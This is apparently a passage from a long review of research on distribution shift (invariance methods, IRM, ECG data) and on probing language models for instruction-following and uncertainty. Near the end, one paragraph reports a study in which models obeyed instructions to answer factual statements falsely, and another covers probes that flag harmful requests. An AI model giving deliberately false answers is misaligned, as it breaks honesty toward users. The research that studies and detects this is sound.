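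In an invented example, 10% of younger and 40% of older patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people at any age. At a hospital where half the patients are older, a positive result means a 57% chance of disease. At a second hospital, where 90% are older, it means a 70% chance. A model trained at the first hospital would therefore underestimate the risk for patients who test positive at the second. Whatever the age mix, the chance of disease after a positive result is 31% for younger patients and 73% for older ones.

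The remedy is therefore to give the model V as an input. Many invariance methods instead force the model's internal features to be independent of V. If age affects the disease, this can also remove information about the disease.

However, adding V can make predictions less robust if V and Y are related only through a confounder and the link between them can shift while the overall rate of disease stays the same. An invariance method is then the better choice. Blaas and colleagues place the CoRe paper among the works on this second case, so their analysis also shows a limit of the earlier method. It shows the same limit for the 2026 method of Saengkyongam and colleagues, which assumes that the environment has no direct effect on the outcome.

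The team simulated three scenarios and compared each model with the best possible one for the new population:

- In the first, V causes the disease and also reverses the meaning of the measurement, so that high values indicate disease in one group and low values in the other. The model without V did worse than random guessing once the share of the second group rose from 40% in training to above 80%. The model with V stayed at the optimum.
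- In the second, V also causes the disease, but the disease affects the measurement so strongly that knowing V adds almost nothing. All the models performed about equally well.
- In the third, a confounder links V and the disease. Neither ordinary model was robust, and the invariance method did slightly better than the model without V.

The invariance method had an advantage in these comparisons because the team chose its settings using results from the shifted populations. It still failed to give robust predictions in the first scenario.

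For real data, they used PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 ECG recordings from 18,885 patients, to predict four groups of heart abnormalities. They raised the share of patients over 74 in the test data from 25% to as much as 90%. Adding age gave small, inconsistent gains for some diagnoses, notably heart attacks and conduction problems. It did not reduce the AUROC, a score for how well a model separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

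The ECG result resembles the second scenario. The team tested whether age added little because the recording already reveals it, but a model could explain only 64% of the variance in age from the ECG. They suggest that the disease may affect the recording much more strongly than age affects the disease, or that the model may not have learned to use age correctly. They also checked that the rate of each abnormality within an age group stayed roughly constant, as the theory requires, but this was expected because they had created the shift by selecting recordings by age. Moving a model to another hospital would be a harder test, since equipment and diagnostic habits could also change.

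### Invariance methods against ordinary training

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues extended the idea of invariance to neural networks in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which became widely known. The paper starts from images of cows on beaches and from invariant causal prediction. Three of its four authors are among the Facebook researchers Heinze-Deml thanks in her thesis. Their method, IRM, needs training data from several known environments, whereas CoRe needs repeated pictures of the same object.

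IRM looks for an internal representation of the data on which one and the same final classifier is the best possible in every environment. The practical version minimizes

$$\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big]$$

where Φ is the network's output and Rᵉ is its average loss in environment e. The second term asks what would happen if we multiplied the output by a number w slightly above or below 1. If that would reduce the loss in some environment, the current predictor is not the best one there, and the penalty is positive.

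In one of their examples, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. The noise in X₁ and Y has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression on both predictors relies almost entirely on X₂, with a coefficient of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, so it fails if someone changes X₂. A regression on X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Invariant causal prediction would reject X₁ because the spread of the errors differs between environments, but IRM can accept it because the best prediction from X₁ is the same in both.

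*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that the method's main theoretical guarantee covers only linear models and requires sufficiently diverse training environments.

A year later, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, published *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They built DomainBed, a common test with seven datasets and nine baseline algorithms, and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the state of the art on all seven datasets. They also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, since a developer normally has no data from the new environment. CoRe needs such a rule for λ, and Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest the largest value that doesn't considerably increase the loss on held-out data. This limits the harm to performance on such data but doesn't show how much protection the chosen value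 gives in a new environment.

Later results on DomainBed are consistent with this. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports average accuracies over five image datasets of 63.3% for ordinary training, 61.6% for IRM and 60.9% for GroupDRO, a method based on worst-case loss. IRM was slightly better than ordinary training on two of the datasets, and most of the gap between their averages comes from DomainNet, where IRM scored 33.9% and ordinary training scored 40.9%.

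Specialized methods can still outperform ordinary training when a cue reverses sharply. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports a test with environments labelled +90%, +80% and −90%, apparently for how strongly a misleading cue agrees with the label. In the last environment, ordinary training reached 21.1%, IRM 21.5% and the paper's method 59.9%. In the other two, the three methods were within about two points of each other. Similarly, in the CoRe experiments, the penalty was most useful after a reversal. The DomainBed results are only indirect evidence about CoRe, because CoRe uses different information.

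The averages may be disappointing because the penalties interfere with learning the task itself. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without increasing the training loss. Such interference is hard to judge from training error, because some increase is unavoidable when a model gives up a cue that works in the training data. CoRe's penalty, for example, raised the training error from 0% to 6% in the task of telling men from women.

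In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) write that no universal algorithm exists and recommend working out the cause of a shift before choosing a remedy. In their fictional example, a model for predicting sepsis fails at a second hospital because the two hospitals use different monitors. Giving more weight to patients who resemble the new ones doesn't help, so the measurements have to be calibrated. The paper offers a framework and case studies rather than a new comparison of methods, but its advice agrees with the healthcare work at Apple, where the right treatment of age depends on the causal graph.

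Butler and colleagues also warn against discarding every unstable relation, since benchmark studies suggest that some remain useful for prediction. They illustrate the difficulty with a case study on skin cancer. Dermatologists often mark suspicious areas, and a model can learn to associate the marks with cancer. Marking habits differ between clinics, so developers might edit the marks out of the images or train on data from several clinics. They would then have to check whether the rest of the image contains enough information for a diagnosis.

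## Whether language models follow instructions, 2020–2026

Heinze-Deml's earlier research deals with how predictors perform under new conditions. A similar problem arises with models that follow instructions, when a familiar instruction comes with a new task or is worded differently. She first studied this at ETH, with small networks that move through a grid, and returned to it at Apple with large language models.

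### New combinations of familiar words

Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt (2020), in *Think before you act*, studied commands that combine known words in new ways. They used gSCAN, a benchmark in which an agent sees a grid of colored shapes, receives a command such as "walk to the big square", and must produce exactly the right sequence of moves. Most of its eight tests use combinations left out of the training data. According to *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced gSCAN, a standard neural network failed all but one test.

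That network encodes the command and the grid and then generates the moves one at a time. Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt made the network predict which cell contains the target before it generates the first move. Training penalizes wrong predictions, and the network uses its predictions to weight its representation of the grid while it chooses the moves. The gSCAN paper had already tested target prediction without this weighting and found no reliable benefit.

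The table shows the percentage of commands that each network carried out exactly.

| Test | Standard network | With the earlier target prediction | With the new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new combinations | 98 | 93 | 94 |
| "Yellow square", when training commands never gave the color of yellow squares | 55 | 61 | 87 |
| Red squares, which were never the target in training | 24 | 12 | 80 |
| "Small" for a circle that training commands never called small | 35 | 51 | 53 |

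The new design scored much higher on the two tests with squares, and its scores on yellow squares varied much less between training runs. An existing method, GECA, did equally well on red squares (79%), but it creates extra training examples, including new grids.

The last test requires the network to treat size as relative, since a circle can be small beside one object and big beside another. The new design did hardly better on this test than the earlier target prediction. When the command gave no color to narrow the choice, accuracy was only about 28% to 42%. The design also did not improve results on the other tests, which require new kinds of movement. *Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding* (2020) later reported some success on one of these, where every other model in its comparison had failed.

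### Predicting compliance before the answer

The two Apple papers concern whether large language models follow instructions, meaning whether an answer obeys a stated constraint, regardless of whether it is good or true. Juyeon Heo of the University of Cambridge led both during an internship at Apple. Both build on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts covering 25 types of instruction. Each prompt combines a task, such as writing a résumé, with a constraint that a simple program can check, such as avoiding certain words.

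Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, tried to predict compliance from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They trained linear probes, which are simple linear classifiers. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the probe learns weights w and a constant b and computes a score:

$$s(h)=w^\top h+b$$

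A high score predicts that the answer will follow the instruction. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure.

In IFEval, each type of instruction comes with its own tasks, so a probe might learn to recognize the task instead of signs of success. To prevent this, the team used GPT-4 to generate 100 tasks and paired every task with the same five types of instruction:

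- include certain keywords
- avoid certain words
- use a word at least a given number of times
- include a given number of placeholders in square brackets
- end with an exact phrase

They tested two sizes of Llama-2-chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini. They trained a probe on 70 tasks and tested it on the other 30 to see whether it worked on new tasks. To check whether it also worked on new types of instruction, they trained it on four types and tested it on the fifth. The table gives the AUROC for activations from an early layer, after the model has processed the prompt but before it starts generating a response.

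| Model | Unseen tasks | Unseen instruction types |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The probes predicted success fairly well on unseen tasks but were close to chance on unseen types of instruction. Training on a wider range of instructions did not help. With 23 types and 20 tasks for each, the average score on unseen types was still between 0.44 and 0.57. For unseen tasks, activations from the end of the answer were about as informative as activations from before the answer began. Activations from halfway through the answer were much less informative, with scores between 0.54 and 0.58.

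Heo and colleagues suggest that models may already "know" whether they will comply before they start writing, although no single signal works for every type of instruction. The success rates in their appendix suggest a simpler possibility, that the signals may reflect the type of instruction. Llama-2-7B succeeded on 86% of the prompts that required a repeated word but only 19% of those that prohibited words. A classifier that ranked prompts only by the success rate for their instruction type would have an AUROC across all five types of 0.81 for Llama-2-7B, 0.85 for Llama-2-13B, 0.79 for Mistral-7B and 0.91 for Phi-3-mini.

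The real probes scored slightly lower than this for every model, and the four models ranked in the same order. The paper does not specify whether the test on unseen tasks combined the five types. If the test did, the probes may mostly have recognized the type of instruction, which would also explain why they failed on types they had not seen. Separate scores for each type would show whether they had learned anything more.

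### Pushing the activations

The weights w also define a direction in the space of activations. To find out whether this direction affects behavior, the team changed the last layer's activations before the answer began:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h+\alpha w$$

Here α sets the size of the push. The push raises the probe's score by construction, so the experiment tests whether it also improves the answers. The team also pushed the activations in random directions for comparison. The table shows how often the models followed the instruction.

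| Model | No push | Random direction | Probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 57% | 55% | 59% |
| Llama-2-13B | 61% | 54% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 56% | 64% |
| Phi-3-mini | 71% | 63% | 74% |

In one example, a model had to include three keywords in a résumé. It used one of them before the push and all three after it. GPT-4's ratings of how well the answers performed the task did not fall.

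These gains are some evidence that the direction influences compliance, but they are too small and uncertain to show that it normally causes compliance. With about 500 prompts, a gain of two points is 10 answers and a gain of six points is 30. The random pushes reduced success in every model, so comparing the probe's direction with them overstates its benefit. The team also tested the direction on the same prompts they had used to learn it. They report similar but slightly worse results on separate prompts.

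If the direction controlled compliance, pushing the opposite way should reduce it. When the team tried this on two models, success fell to 54% for Mistral-7B and 60% for Phi-3-mini. But pushes in random directions reduced it to 56% and 63%, and the team does not consider the difference significant. They had kept these pushes small to preserve the quality of the answers, so a stronger push might have had a clearer effect.

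Even a large effect would show only that pushing the activations along the direction can change answers. Researchers could test whether a model normally relies on the direction by removing it from the activations and seeing whether compliance falls.

A small effect does not rule out an important role either. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) copied activations from the end of an instruction into a run of the model without that instruction. They measured how far this moved the correct answer up the model's ranking of possible next words. Copying two layers together often helped more than the sum of the gains from copying each alone, so an experiment that changes a single layer, as Heo's did, could underestimate the effect. However, Bigoulaeva and her co-authors studied how models represent which instruction they have received, not whether they will obey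 it.

### Phrasing and difficulty

Heo and colleagues then examined what the direction might represent. They took 20 prompts that prohibited certain words and either replaced the task with a more familiar one, made the instruction easier, or reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For each kind of change, they made five versions of every prompt, averaged their activations and subtracted those of the original. They measured how closely this difference lined up with the probe's direction.

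In both Llama models, rewording the prompt aligned most closely with the direction. The team concludes that the direction is related more to phrasing than to the difficulty of the task or instruction, which may explain why rewording a prompt can help. The test measures only changes in activations, on 20 prompts of one type, and not whether the reworded prompts led to more or fewer correct answers.

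### Recognizing an answer that breaks the instruction

A model that cannot always comply would still be more useful if it could warn the user when it had probably failed. Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, tested this on the same four models. Heinze-Deml is again a co-author. They compared six measures of uncertainty:

- Verbalized confidence is a score from 0 to 9 that the model gives to an answer.
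- For p(true), the model receives a question with two options, (A) the response follows the instructions or (B) it does not. The measure is the probability that the model assigns to "A".
- Normalized p(true) divides the probability of "A" by the combined probability of "A" and "B".
- Perplexity measures how unlikely the words of the answer were, on average, according to the model.
- Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of all the words, so long answers usually get low values.
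- Mean token entropy measures how widely the model spread its predictions over possible next words.

Some common measures for factual questions are based on whether several of the model's answers to the same question agree. These measures do not suit instruction-following well, because two different answers can both follow the instruction.

On IFEval, the AUROC of the six measures ranged from 0.43 to 0.61, and most scores were close to 0.5. The team found three reasons why IFEval is a poor test of uncertainty:

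- Wrong answers tend to be longer. Llama-2-7B's averaged 298 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 241 for its correct ones. A measure that depends on length can therefore seem to detect errors. For some types of instruction, the correct answers are longer.
- Confidence also reflects how well the answer performs the task. Llama-2-7B gave an average score of 7.4 to good answers that broke the instruction and 7.0 to poor answers that followed it.
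- Some models make more obvious mistakes than others. When GPT-4 rated compliance from 0 to 9, the gap between correct and wrong answers was 1.1 points for Llama-2-13B but only 0.5 for Llama-2-7B. The smaller model therefore had a harder job recognizing its own errors.

The wording of the confidence question probably contributes to the second problem, because it has the model rate the answer's "overall performance" and never mentions compliance.

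The team built a controlled benchmark to remove these problems. GPT-4 wrote correct, completely wrong and subtly wrong answers of similar length, and the team kept only those that performed the task well. Every model then judged the same answers. In one example, a résumé had to include the words "friends" and "Hanson". The completely wrong version contained neither, and the subtly wrong one contained only "Hanson".

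The easy test compares correct answers with completely wrong ones, and the hard test with subtly wrong ones. A third, realistic test uses answers written by five language models, with their natural differences in length. The team also trained linear probes to recognize correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the four models.

| Measure | Easy | Hard | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
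| Verbalized confidence | 0.64–0.71 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.48–0.53 |
| Normalized p(true) | 0.54–0.72 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.51–0.56 |
| p(true) | 0.45–0.56 | 0.44–0.48 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Perplexity | 0.58–0.62 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.42–0.52 |
| Sequence probability | 0.42–0.48 | 0.47–0.52 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.43–0.57 | 0.46–0.57 | 0.46–0.51 |
| Linear probe | 0.72–0.79 | 0.51–0.58 | 0.61–0.72 |

Sequence probability was useful only on the realistic test, where wrong answers were longer. Asking a model for its confidence worked moderately well when the error was obvious. No method worked reliably on subtle errors, which matter most because users are more likely to miss them.

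The probes did better than the models' stated confidence on the easy test. Heo and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' activations contain information about errors that is missing from their stated confidence. That is plausible, but the comparison favors the probes because they, unlike the other methods, were trained on answers labelled correct or wrong.

Some of the realistic scores also rest on very little data. Each score is an average over eight categories of instruction, and the category that requires a particular language has only 12 answers in total. The probe for Llama-2-13B scored a perfect 1.0 in that category. Without that category, its average falls from 0.64 to 0.59.

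### Newer models

The models in both papers date from 2023 and 2024, and later models are much better at following simple instructions. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 46 models in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on IFEval, compared with 61.6% for an old version of GPT-3.5.

They also built a harder version, IFEval++, by adding nine variants to each of the 541 prompts. Three variants reword the prompt, three add another constraint, and three change a detail such as the required number of words. A model passes a group of ten prompts only if every answer satisfies the original constraint or its changed version. GPT-5 passed 78.4% of the groups. The best open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, passed 71.0%, and the weakest model in the study passed 22.2%.

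Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all ten variants. A model that was right 95.9% of the time, with errors falling at random, would do so only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, so its errors were probably concentrated in certain groups of prompts. Rewording alone had a fairly small effect, much smaller than one might infer from the score for all ten variants. GPT-5 satisfied the original and all three reworded versions in 90.4% of cases, compared with 86.5% for the original and the three versions with an added constraint. GPT-5 appeared in 2025, and newer models may be more consistent.

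Dong and colleagues found that the best remedy was to generate several answers and reject the bad ones. With this method, the small model Qwen3-4B overtook Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The method requires a way to recognize bad answers. A program can check word counts and keywords, but many everyday instructions can't be checked this way.

### Later work on probes and stated confidence

Heinze-Deml has no known later paper on instruction-following. In 2026 she returned to the subject of changing environments with a paper on anti-causal domain generalization. Other researchers have continued to study what probes can detect.

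Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to judge factual statements as true or false and sometimes told them to answer incorrectly. On simple statements, Llama-3.1-8B usually obeyed, and its accuracy fell from 97% to 10%. Linear probes could predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False" under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. This is easier than predicting compliance, because the probe only has to detect which of two words comes next.

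A probe can also succeed by detecting particular words in the prompt. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a probe that identifies which of two instructions a model has received, and tests it on phrasings left out of its training. The probe worked on these new phrasings at two deep layers, 24 and 32, but depended on the exact wording at shallower ones.

Probes for harmful requests have a similar weakness. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that such probes kept similar AUROC scores when researchers moved them from a base model to later versions of it. However, on an independent set of prompts, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. A cutoff chosen on one dataset also did not carry over to another, so anyone using such a probe has to adjust it on their own data.

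Language models still struggle to put uncertainty into words, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor additional training has solved the problem. Models do better when they receive several of their own sampled answers and summarize how these differ. In *Adaptive Platt Scaling with Causal Interpretations for Self-Reflective Language Model Uncertainty Estimates*, Sicilia and Alikhani (2025) approach the problem through domain adaptation, the study of how to adapt a model trained on one distribution to another. They consider it a promising way to analyze the confidence that models report.
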